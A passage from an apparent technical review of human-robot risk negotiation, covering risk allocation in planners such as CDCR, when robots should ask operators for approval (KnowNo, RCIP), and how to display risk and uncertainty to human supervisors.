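The eruption is the only uncertain duration in the example, but a real dive has many, mostly travel times between survey sites. The planner has to divide the permitted risk among them. For each one, it chooses a range of durations to prepare for, and the risk allocated is the chance that the actual duration falls outside that range. The allocated risks together must not exceed the risk bound.

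Suppose a robot makes two trips, each with a normally distributed duration averaging 60 minutes, and the risk bound is 5%. The standard deviation is 5 minutes for the first trip and 20 minutes for the second.

| Risk allocated to the first trip | Risk allocated to the second trip | Total time to reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 175 min |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 169 min |
| 1% | 4% | 167 min |

The planner should allocate most of the risk to the unpredictable trip, because preparing for its unlikely delays takes the most time. If the robot has only 168 minutes, the planner can make the plan work by reallocating the risk, without asking the scientist to give anything up.

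Adding the risks gives a cautious estimate, as it does for the steps of a path. If the two trips are independent, a robot with 167 minutes will be late about 1.2% of the time, because spare time from one trip often covers a long delay on the other. A scientist who refuses this plan because 5% is too risky may be refusing a real risk close to 1%.

After allocating the risk, the planner checks whether the robot could meet every requirement no matter which combination of outcomes occurs within the chosen ranges. The robot may react to what has already happened, but it can't know what will happen next. If the check fails, it produces a *conflict*, a set of inequalities that together show why the plan can't work.

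Yu and colleagues give a small abstract example, which could describe the following situation. A vent erupts between 10 and 15 minutes after a robot arrives, and the robot has to switch on its lights exactly one minute before the eruption. This is impossible because the robot can't know when the eruption will start. The conflict has two parts:

- The permitted window for switching on the lights is narrower than the uncertainty about the eruption (zero minutes compared with five).
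- The robot has to act before the eruption.

Removing either part resolves the conflict. If the scientist accepts any time from one to six minutes before the eruption, the robot can switch on the lights nine minutes after it arrives. If the scientist lets the robot wait for the eruption to begin, the robot can react to it. The planner could also prepare for fewer possible eruption times, which reduces the uncertainty but increases the risk.

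CDCR uses these conflicts to decide which changes are worth trying. It keeps a queue of candidate plans, ordered by cost, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the cheapest candidate from the queue. The first one makes no changes to the requirements.
2. If the candidate leaves a known conflict unresolved, create a new candidate for each way of resolving it and add these to the queue.
3. If the candidate resolves every known conflict, check whether the robot could carry it out.
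4. If the robot could, propose the plan. Otherwise, record the new conflict and return the candidate to the queue.

The cost of a candidate is:

f_Δ(Δ, Δ′) + Σ f_j(change to requirement j)

Here Δ is the original risk bound, Δ′ is the new one, and each function f measures how undesirable a change is. For each new candidate, an optimizer looks for the least undesirable changes that resolve the known conflicts and keep the allocated risk within Δ′. The search is best-first, so the first plan that passes the check should be the one with the least undesirable changes.

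CDCR stores a refusal as another conflict. If the scientist allows at most 4 hours, the current plan of 4 hours and 10 minutes violates the new requirement. The planner puts that plan back in the queue and searches again, and every later proposal must stay within 4 hours. The scientist can also change the amount of risk allowed, for example by accepting 10% for an unimportant task. But the published procedure only adds requirements, so a scientist who hastily rules something out may lose the best plan for the rest of the conversation.

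The scientist's refusal of the 7.3% risk is harder to store, because it doesn't contain a number. If the software interprets it as "less than 7.3%", the next proposal could have a risk of 7.2%. In the example, the system returns to 5%, so it presumably treats the original bound as fixed. Yu and colleagues don't explain how the software should interpret such a refusal.

### What the tests measured

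Yu and colleagues tested CDCR on 2,000 simulated dives with random numbers of vehicles, survey locations, mission lengths and risk bounds. They gave it 30 seconds per dive, which they say is usually the longest users will wait. It solved 453 of the 2,000 problems when durations followed normal distributions, and 1,640 when they followed uniform distributions, which make every duration within a range equally likely.

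The difference comes from the optimizer, which must handle a curved risk function when durations are normally distributed. Optimization can take up to 90% of the computing time. Even so, CDCR solved most normal-distribution problems with fewer than 100 constraints. Yu and colleagues consider that many constraints enough to model a ten-hour survey with several robots.

The faster method would give the scientist different risk values. In the tests, the uniform distributions end two standard deviations from the mean, so in the eruption example the volcano would be equally likely to erupt at any time between 9:00 and 11:00. The 4-hour plan doesn't cover the last 15 minutes of that period, so its risk would be 12.5%, compared with 7.3% under the normal distribution. With a limit of 4 hours and 15 minutes, the risk would be zero instead of 2.9%. A scientist could therefore accept or refuse the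 same plan depending on which distribution the engineers chose.

The tests measured only how quickly the software produced its first proposal, so they don't show how long the search takes after several refusals. They also don't show how well people make these decisions, because no people took part. Yu and colleagues write that the system significantly reduced oceanographers' workload, but they give no measurements to support this.

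### Suggesting a different goal

Sometimes a few extra minutes won't help, and the person would be better off with a different goal. MIT CSAIL's *Uhura* describes an on-board assistant for drivers that negotiates when a travel plan isn't feasible. It can ask whether arriving 10 minutes late is acceptable, suggest another restaurant, or ask how much risk the driver will take. In an example from the trade magazine Design World, switching to TGI Friday's raises the probability of success to 99%.

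Most earlier planners dropped a requirement when they couldn't meet it. In *Collaborative diagnosis of over-subscribed temporal plans*, Yu designed Uhura to weaken requirements slightly instead, because people usually want to keep as much of their plan as possible. Uhura can also weaken the description of a goal. If a traveller can't eat at a Korean restaurant and still reach Penn Station on time, Uhura can widen the search to Chinese restaurants. It finds the candidates in a database and ranks them with a language model that measures how similar two phrases are in meaning.

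In *Resolving Over-constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2016) asked nine people to plan everyday activities with this version. It found a solution in 52 of 54 sessions, compared with 43 when the software could only change times. More kinds of alternatives seem to make a solution easier to find, although the study was small and the participants risked little from a poor suggestion.

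Choosing substitutes by similarity in meaning could be dangerous when a robot handles hazardous material. "Ethanol" and "methanol" probably appear in similar sentences, but methanol is much more poisonous. If a robot proposes a substitute object or material, its software needs to recalculate the risk from the beginning.

### Alternatives that barely differ

*Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* (Yu, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two refusals. A scientist named Rich has an underwater vehicle for 180 minutes. He wants to visit one asphalt mound and one methane seep, with at least 45 minutes at the mound he prefers and either 60 minutes at seep X or 65 minutes at seep Y. The planner scores each plan by adding the values of the sites and subtracting a penalty for every change to his requirements.

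| | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seep | Y | X | Y |
| Minimum time at the mound | 39 min | 42.5 min | 44 min |
| Minimum time at the seep | 65 min | 57.5 min | 55 min |
| Mission limit | 185 min | 180 min | 180 min |
| Score | 171.5 | 169.25 | 169 |

Rich answers the first proposal by ruling out a longer mission, and the second by asking for at least 44 minutes at the mound. Each answer leads to a noticeably different plan, though the scores are within 1.5% of each other.

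If Rich had only said "no", the planner could have answered with a near-copy of the first proposal, because it can change times by any amount. One such copy extends the mission by 5.1 minutes instead of 5 and shortens the time at the mound by 5.9 minutes instead of 6. It scores 171.499, much better than the plan Rich saw next. A planner that only avoided exact repetition could keep offering him near-copies.

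Yu and colleagues deliberately keep changes small, which suits someone whose schedule is slightly too full but is less suitable when an operator thinks the whole approach is too dangerous. If an operator refuses to let Valkyrie reach around the stack of books, a path one millimetre further away is only technically a new proposal. The software could ask whether the operator objects to the method, the risk or the time, and then require the next plan to differ in that respect.

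A difference in estimated risk should also be large enough to distinguish from chance. An operator who refuses one of Valkyrie's single-arm plans and accepts the other for its slightly lower risk values may gain nothing, because the simulations were too few to show which plan was safer.

### When no alternative is acceptable

Some refusals should end the search for another plan. In one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tasks, a phone lies in a strong magnetic field, and the robot can push it out of the way before starting work. An operator who refuses the original plan because of the phone can expect a better one. But if somebody has asked the robot to cut a battery with a knife, using the other hand won't make the task safe. If the planner kept proposing alternatives, the operator might eventually tire of refusing and approve one.

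CDCR stops when it runs out of candidates, and the conflicts it has found show why. A scientist may learn, for example, that no plan can combine a 4-hour limit with a 45-minute return and a 5% risk. This is more useful than a bare failure message because the scientist can see what would have to change.

A planner may also run out of time. With normal distributions, CDCR failed to solve 1,547 of the 2,000 test problems within 30 seconds, and some of them might have had a solution. Valkyrie's footstep planner stops after ten seconds because it would otherwise search forever if no path existed. The operator needs to know whether the software has proved that no plan exists or has only stopped searching. Someone who confuses the two might give up on a feasible job or accept more risk than necessary.

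In Al-Hussaini and colleagues' system, an operator who finds no acceptable plan can take over by remote control, which can be safer when the robot's model of the machine is unreliable. The software checks each small manual movement for collisions, but the paper describes no risk value for doing the whole job manually. The operator may therefore wrongly assume that manual control is safer than a plan with a stated risk.

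The operator can also decide to do nothing. None of these systems seems to list this as a proposal with its own risks and benefits, and their risk values would be misleading if they did. In the eruption example, the risk is the chance of breaking a requirement, such as arriving before the eruption. A robot that stays on the ship is certain to miss the eruption, so doing nothing has a risk of 100% and looks worse than any dive. Valkyrie's index, by contrast, would nearly always make doing nothing look best, because a robot that stands still away from obstacles has almost no risk of a collision or a fall.

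A fair comparison has to include the benefit of success and the harm of failure, both measured against leaving things as they are. Call the benefit V, the harm C and the probability of failure p. On average, the dive is better than staying on the ship if:

(1 − p) × V > p × C

At a risk of 7.3%, the dive is worthwhile as long as a failure is less than 12.7 times as bad as a success is good. At 5%, the limit is 19 times. If a failed dive only wastes an afternoon, either plan is probably worth trying, but if it could destroy an expensive vehicle, the scientist may prefer to stay on the ship. In nuclear cleanup, doing nothing can also be harmful, because a leaking container will keep leaking.

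### Raising the risk bound

In the eruption conversation, the system asks for a higher risk bound as soon as the scientist limits the mission to 4 hours. A higher bound gives the planner more freedom. Accepting it is tempting for the scientist because they don't have to shorten the survey or return the vehicle late, and any harm comes later, if at all. An operator who is tired of negotiating may accept a risk that they would have rejected at the start.

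The order of the requests depends on the cost functions. To repair the 4-hour plan, the planner needs either 2.3 percentage points of risk or about 6 minutes from the return trip. If one percentage point counts the same as one minute, the planner will ask for the extra risk first, because 2.3 is less than 6. When the cost functions are proportional to the size of the change, it will leave the risk bound unchanged only if a percentage point counts for more than about three minutes. Few scientists will have thought about how to weigh risk against time, so the engineers may end up choosing the exchange rate for them.

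CDCR has two useful protections. It calculates the penalty for a higher risk bound from the original value, so splitting one large increase into several small ones doesn't reduce the penalty. An interface could likewise show the original 5% next to every new request. Whoever sets up the problem can also mark the risk bound as fixed. The planner would then have skipped the request for 7.3% and had to find the missing six minutes elsewhere.

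## When should the robot ask?

Every question takes some of the operator's time and attention. A robot that asks about everything is slower than one that asks rarely, and it may not be safer, because an operator who has answered fifty questions may not read the next one properly.

### A rule for when asking pays

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A robot has a proposal ready and can either carry it out or ask first. Let:

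- p be the chance that the proposal is bad;
- L be the loss if the robot carries out a bad proposal;
- d be the chance that the operator catches a bad proposal;
- c be the cost of asking;
- f be the chance that the operator refuses a good proposal;
- g be the cost of that refusal.

If the robot doesn't ask, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, it always pays c. It still loses L if the proposal is bad and the operator misses this, and it loses g if the operator refuses a good proposal:

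expected loss with asking = c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fg

Asking pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·g

Whether the robot should ask depends on how carefully the operator checks its proposals. Suppose that p = 0.02, L = 1,000, c = 2, f = 0.05 and g = 20. The right-hand side is then 2.98. If the operator catches half of all bad proposals, the left-hand side is 10, so the robot should ask. If the operator catches only a tenth, the left-hand side is 2, so the robot should not ask.

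This means a less attentive operator should get fewer questions. At d = 0.5, asking is worthwhile for any proposal with more than about a 0.6% chance of being bad, but at d = 0.1 that threshold rises to about 3%.

People can also give wrong answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) covers a similar decision for a robot that has just failed at something. The robot can try the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The published figures correspond to a penalty of 1 for a repair, another 10 if it is the wrong repair, and 3 for a question. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, it should act, because the expected penalty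 is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts.

The two options carry the same penalty when the robot is right about 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking a question is 1 instead of 3, this break-even point rises to 82%. At a penalty of 6, it falls to 24%, and at 10, the robot should never ask.

A robot may also be able to find the answer itself, for instance by checking another sensor. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice for software agents, which can search for missing information before asking for it. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the fee for a question is 1.5 or less. It tolerates one failed search if the fee is 3, three failed searches if the fee is 8, and six if the fee is 60.

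The workload a question creates also depends on who has to answer it. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for robots that pick up food for people who can't feed themselves. The method predicts a question's workload from its type and timing. They trained the prediction on data from 106 people, 14 of whom had mobility limitations. The workload was higher for users with mobility limitations, and the method adjusts its questions to account for this. The robot may therefore need to interrupt these users less than others, even though they most need its help.

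The operator's skill also matters, but a robot can't observe it directly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats both the operator's skill and whether help would improve the robot's progress as hidden quantities in the decision.

So far, the rule has treated the operator's detection rate, d, as fixed, but it probably falls as the robot asks more questions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing warnings that frequent confirmation requests cause alarm fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals. On average, two are bad, and 1.5 of those are among the 20 proposals with the highest risk values. If the robot asks only about these 20 and the operator catches half of the bad ones, asking prevents a loss of 750 and causes a loss of 58.5. If the robot asks about all 100 and the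 operator catches only a tenth of the bad ones, asking prevents a loss of 200 and causes a loss of 298. Asking less often can therefore prevent more harm, provided that most of the bad proposals have high risk values.

A robot should sometimes ask regardless of this calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this kind of comparison between acting, asking and doing nothing to assistants built on language models, but it rules out external actions when the assistant doesn't know whether it is authorized. The assistant can still ask for authorization. By the same reasoning, a robot that isn't allowed to open a valve should ask first, even if its operator would probably miss a problem.

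### How KnowNo decides when to ask

To use the rule, a robot needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a large language model. These models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, so KnowNo uses past examples to work out how far to trust the scores.

Suppose somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score, perhaps 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one. KnowNo uses a technique called conformal prediction to decide which options are plausible enough to keep:

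1. Engineers collect example situations, 400 in these experiments, and label the right option in each.
2. The software records the score that the model gave to the right option in each example.
3. It sets a threshold that enough of these scores reach. For a target of 85%, the right option has to reach the threshold in at least 341 of the 400 examples.
4. In a new situation, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

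The robot asks at a threshold of 0.3 because both bowls remain, but goes ahead at 0.4 because only the plastic bowl remains.

In general, let N be the number of examples and ε the permitted error rate. The software calculates 1 minus the score of the right option for every example, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. The set C of plausible options contains every option with a score of at least 1 − q, and:

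P(the right option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is an average over all the sets of examples the engineers could have collected. They have only one set, which might be unusually easy. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they have. For a target of 85% and 400 examples, they calibrate for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

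A guarantee for each step isn't enough for tasks with several steps, because the chances of an error accumulate. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and uses the lowest score that the right option received at any step.

The guarantee holds even if the language model is bad at the task, because the robot asks for help more often with a worse model. In a kitchen test, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of tasks with Google's PaLM 2-L. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, it asked in 86%. With both models, 87% of plans were correct.

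### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers choosing the right option, but not carrying it out. In the kitchen test with PaLM 2-L, 87% of the plans were correct, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples. This is a reasonable assumption for a kitchen where the robot works every day, but much less so for a damaged nuclear building that nobody has entered for years.

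KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people chose the wrong option for one question in ten, the share of correct plans in the kitchen could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points, to about 80%, below the target. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration.

The permitted errors aren't equally serious either. If the right option is missing from the set, a person who sees the set can stop the robot, and the task fails harmlessly. But if the only option in the set is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking anyone. KnowNo counts both as failures and doesn't distinguish between putting an apple in the wrong bin and microwaving a metal bowl.

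With KnowNo, the robot asks what the person wants when an instruction is ambiguous, whereas in the approval loop the operator decides whether a risk is acceptable. A clear instruction to do something dangerous could leave only one plausible option, in which case the robot would not ask. A robot for hazardous work would therefore need a risk value as well.

Even with careful calibration, a robot using KnowNo often asks for help. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. Its plans were right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked. In the kitchen, asking in 67% of tasks raised the proportion of correct plans from 62% to 87%, or one error avoided for every 2.7 questions. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong plan is more than 2.7 times as bad as a question, which is obviously true for the metal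 bowl but may not be for the apple.

### Limiting questions as well as errors

KnowNo lets the user limit the robot's errors but not how often it asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which lets the user limit both. For example, a user could ask for a failure rate of at most 20% and agree to help in at most 10% of tasks.

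RCIP has two adjustable settings, the threshold for keeping an option and the "temperature", which spreads the model's scores out or concentrates them on a few options. The software tries 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures. For each combination, it uses 400 calibration examples to estimate how often the robot would leave out the right action and how often it would ask. It keeps a combination only if a statistical test shows with 99% confidence that the true rates are within the user's limits. The test accounts for the number of combinations, since a few would otherwise pass by luck.

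Sometimes no combination passes, and the user has to accept more errors or more questions, or find a better model. This is useful to know before the robot starts work.

RCIP also avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change what the robot does. If the robot can't tell whether a person is sorting by "vegetables" or "produce", but a carrot goes in the same bin either way, it can put the carrot there without asking.

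Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo in four settings:

| Setting | Correct plans without help | Tasks with help, KnowNo | Tasks with help, RCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles in narrow hallways (simulated) | 59% | 58% | 27% |
| Robot and person moving around a house (simulated) | 61% | 58% | 0% |
| Sorting household objects (real robot) | 58% | 98% | 87% |
| Sorting with two arms (real robot) | 40% | 93% | 85% |

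Both methods produced about the same proportion of correct plans, 86% to 88% in the simulations and 75% or 76% on the real robots. RCIP asked less often in every setting, but the real robots still needed help with most tasks.

The 0% help rate in the house is hard to explain. RCIP produced correct plans there 86% of the time without asking, while a robot that always took the model's most confident action, also without asking, was correct only 61% of the time. Lidard and colleagues attribute the low help rate to the temperature setting and to merging intentions that lead to the same action, but they don't explain this gap. The largest reduction in help they report, 58 percentage points, comes from this setting. The reductions on the real robots, 8 and 11 points, are probably a better guide.

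Better predictions can reduce the number of questions a robot asks more than better calibration can. In the hallways, RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% with a model that was right 68% of the time without help, instead of 59%.

The limit on questions is weaker in multi-step tasks, because one wrong action can lead the robot into situations that the calibration didn't cover. If the user limits errors to 15% and questions to 20%, RCIP guarantees only that the robot will ask for help in at most 35% of these tasks. Like KnowNo, RCIP assumes that the person gives a correct and meaningful answer.

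### Newer methods

*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets of plausible options, so the robot asks fewer questions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions work on why a robot is uncertain, which separates ambiguous instructions from tasks that are simply difficult. A person's answer can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but it won't help a robot that lacks the skill to do the job.

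Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, build this distinction into the robot's decision. Their robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the world. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and scores how well each one fits the instruction. Another option is "none of the above". After a calibration similar to KnowNo's, the robot has three possible responses:

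- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and correct its movement, and learns from the correction.

The number of questions depended heavily on how the software obtained the scores. Yuan and colleagues found that having the model reason step by step before scoring the options often led the robot to ask for clarification nearly every time. The robot did better when the model first listed what the user might mean and then scored the outcomes for each meaning. For example, if someone tells the robot to use the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the model has to consider that they may be left-handed.

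When instructions were ambiguous, asking for clarification raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. The robot also needed less physical help. In a task with a cup, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in whenever they wanted to. In a block-insertion task, the rates were closer, at 5% and 6%. These figures count a question as a single step, so they would understate the burden on someone who finds questions disruptive.

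Unlike KnowNo's, the guarantee now accounts for what the robot can do. But it assumes the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate. If the world model wrongly predicts that the block will go in, the robot may be confident for the wrong reason.

### What do people prefer?

People may want a robot to ask even when asking doesn't reduce the expected loss. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four ways of controlling a household robot. The robot could be fully autonomous, learn from the user's demonstrations, or be remotely controlled by a hired professional or by the user. Participants rated how much control they would feel they had over each robot, then ranked the robots for tasks with different risks.

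| Tasks | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | Mostly the autonomous or user-taught robot first |
| Feeding the dog, playing a board game with an ill mother | Most often the user-controlled robot first, with mixed second choices |
| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medication | Overwhelmingly the user-controlled robot first and the autonomous robot last |

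Participants wanted to be more involved as the risk increased, and more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was. They felt more in control with a robot they had taught (a predicted rating of 2.5 out of 5) than with a fully autonomous one (1.5), although both act on their own. Third-party involvement reduced their sense of control more than autonomy did. A household user may therefore be content with fewer questions if they have set the robot's rules themselves.

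The study is limited by its convenience sample of 21 people at an American university. All were between 18 and 34, and 18 were women. They also responded to descriptions without using a robot. More importantly, none of the four robots proposed a plan and waited for approval. The participants preferred to drive the robot themselves in risky tasks, so a button to accept its plan might not satisfy them. Wanting control also doesn't make someone good at it, and some participants ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted that they could operate it well.

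The timing of a question also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment where 48 people supervised software agents through long tasks. Confirming the work at intermediate points took 13.54% less time than the alternative, and 81% of participants preferred it. An earlier formative study found that users disliked checking everything at the end. A robot has even more reason to ask early, because it may not be able to undo a physical action.

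The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey also wanted to be asked first, but less so when they were busy or the task mattered less. Both are good reasons to ask less under the rule, because a question is more disruptive under time pressure and a less important task has a smaller loss. The decision is harder when the task is dangerous and the operator is busy, because the pilots' preference for fewer questions then conflicts with the household users' wish for more control when the risk is high.

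*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes that the robot should plan for such cases in advance. Its planner tracks the state of the task, who has the initiative, how responsive the other party is likely to be, and whether the work is going normally or recovering from a problem. It can then account for how asking a question now would affect the operator's attention later. If the operator is becoming less engaged, the robot might delay the action, ask for confirmation or continue alone.

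The three-page paper formulates this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so existing algorithms can solve it. It presents only the concept and leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version. In practice, a robot would need a reliable way to measure the operator's attention.

The most worrying response to an inattentive operator is for the robot to continue alone. Under the simple rule, which compares asking only with acting, a robot whose operator catches a tenth of bad proposals would act without asking, even though the expected loss from acting is still 20. Unless the job is worth more than that, the robot should wait until the operator can pay attention, or not do the job at all.

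## How should the risk be shown?

Once the robot has decided to ask, it has to present the risk in a form the operator can use. A single number is not enough, because the operator needs to know what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, who would be hurt, how sure the system is, and how the plan compares with the alternatives.

### One proposal in three forms

Suppose a robot proposes to carry a sealed container of radioactive liquid across a room. In 50 simulated runs, it dropped the container twice. In this invented example, a designer could show the risk in three ways:

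| What the operator sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| An amber light | The kind of accident, its probability and its severity |
| "Risk: 4%" | What has a 4% chance of happening, and how bad it would be |
| "In about 4 of 100 attempts, the grip slips and the container falls. It would probably leak, and the room would have to close for a week. Nobody is in the room." | How reliable the estimate is, and whether another plan is safer |

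The amber light is the quickest to read, but its meaning depends on its boundaries. If amber covers risks from 3% to 10%, a plan with a 3.1% risk looks the same as one with 9.9%, and worse than one with 2.9%. Operators need to see the boundaries to judge whether they suit the job.

The percentage allows finer comparisons, but it's easy to misread. It could be the chance of dropping the container, of touching anything, or of not finishing. In the eruption conversation, 7.3% was the chance of breaking any requirement, so a robot that came back one minute late would count as a failure. A scientist who mistook that figure for the chance of losing the vehicle would be far too cautious.

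The longer description answers more of the operator's questions, but it doesn't show how uncertain the risk estimate is. Two drops in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The display could add this range and the best alternative ("two-handed carry: about 1 in 100, six minutes longer"), but each addition takes time to read and may not lead to better decisions. Most experiments on this come from aviation and military research and use software that recommends a course of action to a person.

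### Showing how sure the system is

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A pilot can't tell from an overall reliability figure which pieces of advice are doubtful. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to keep adjusting their trust in AI systems when performance changes or another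 source disagrees.

But the updates also caused a problem. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), these pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always rejects it will be right only 40% of the time. Low confidence is a good reason to check the advice, but not to assume the opposite is true.

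In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each chose between two plans for uninhabited vehicles in 200 missions. The software recommended a plan and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a label on each recommendation showed whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

Such experiments should measure correct acceptance and correct rejection separately, because a student who agreed with everything would be right in 75% of missions but would never catch a mistake.

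Overall, the confidence labels made no difference to accuracy, workload, or any other outcome, although the students did use them. When the software was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also accepted fewer of the right ones, took longer, and found the work harder.

Here is how these effects can cancel out, again with invented numbers. Of 100 low-confidence proposals, 60 are good and 40 are bad:

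| | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a confidence label | 54 of 60 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 70 |
| With a confidence label | 45 of 60 (75%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 70 |

The label makes the operator more suspicious of every proposal, but no better at telling good from bad. The operator catches nine more bad proposals and refuses nine more good ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. Whether the label is useful therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It is well worth having if a bad proposal spills radioactive liquid and a refusal delays the work by ten minutes.

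Earlier studies that Tatasciore and colleagues review also had mixed results. People judging whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange did no better when an aid gave its confidence as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. But alarms with an intermediate warning ("potentially too high") worked better than alarms that could show only "ok" or "too high".

### Showing the reasons for a plan

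Showing reasons helped the students more than confidence labels did. In half of their missions, the display also showed which environmental factors the software had used and their predicted effect on each plan. With this information, the students decided faster and more accurately, and reported less workload and more trust.

Researchers call this kind of information agent transparency. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, divide it into three levels:

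- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plan.
- Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, its chance of success and its uncertainty.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the three levels of detail with people who directed a team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the software offered a preferred plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and in three of the eight the preferred plan was wrong because the software lacked relevant information, such as a change in the commander's intentions.

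Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task but separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The table compares the fullest display in each study with the most basic one:

| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most basic display | Plan only | Plan and reasons |
| Fullest display | Plan, reasons and predictions, including uncertainty | Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty |
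| Correct acceptance | Higher | Higher |
| Correct rejection | Higher | Higher |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |
| Response time | No increase | Longer |

This is a better result than the confidence labels produced, because people accepted more good plans and also rejected more bad ones. It doesn't show how much the uncertainty information contributed, though, because the fullest display in the later study added both predictions and uncertainty to the most basic one.

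Other results suggest that showing uncertainty has a smaller or less welcome effect. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies of such interfaces, reports that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle-management interface, usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance improved. Chen and colleagues also describe a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. Showing the mule's predictions helped people understand its behaviour, but adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

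The gains in the vehicle experiments may also depend on why the software was wrong. The participants had information that the software lacked, so they could read its reasons and notice what was missing. A nuclear operator who knows that a certain pipe is fragile could do the same. But if a robot's estimate of its own grip is wrong, its explanation will contain the same mistake, and the operator may have no other information to check it against.

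More detail can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a convoy and a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and some saw the reason with a time, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the new route, the reason helped them choose better and made them less complacent, but those who also saw the time did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

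The time showed the report's age, but a hurried reader could easily think the fog was an hour away. A bare "± 3%" next to a risk value might be just as confusing. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped overall. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

It's also uncertain how far these results apply to robots that carry out whole tasks. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant automation. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out entire procedures, which is closer to what a robot does after approval.

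### Drawing the plan in the room

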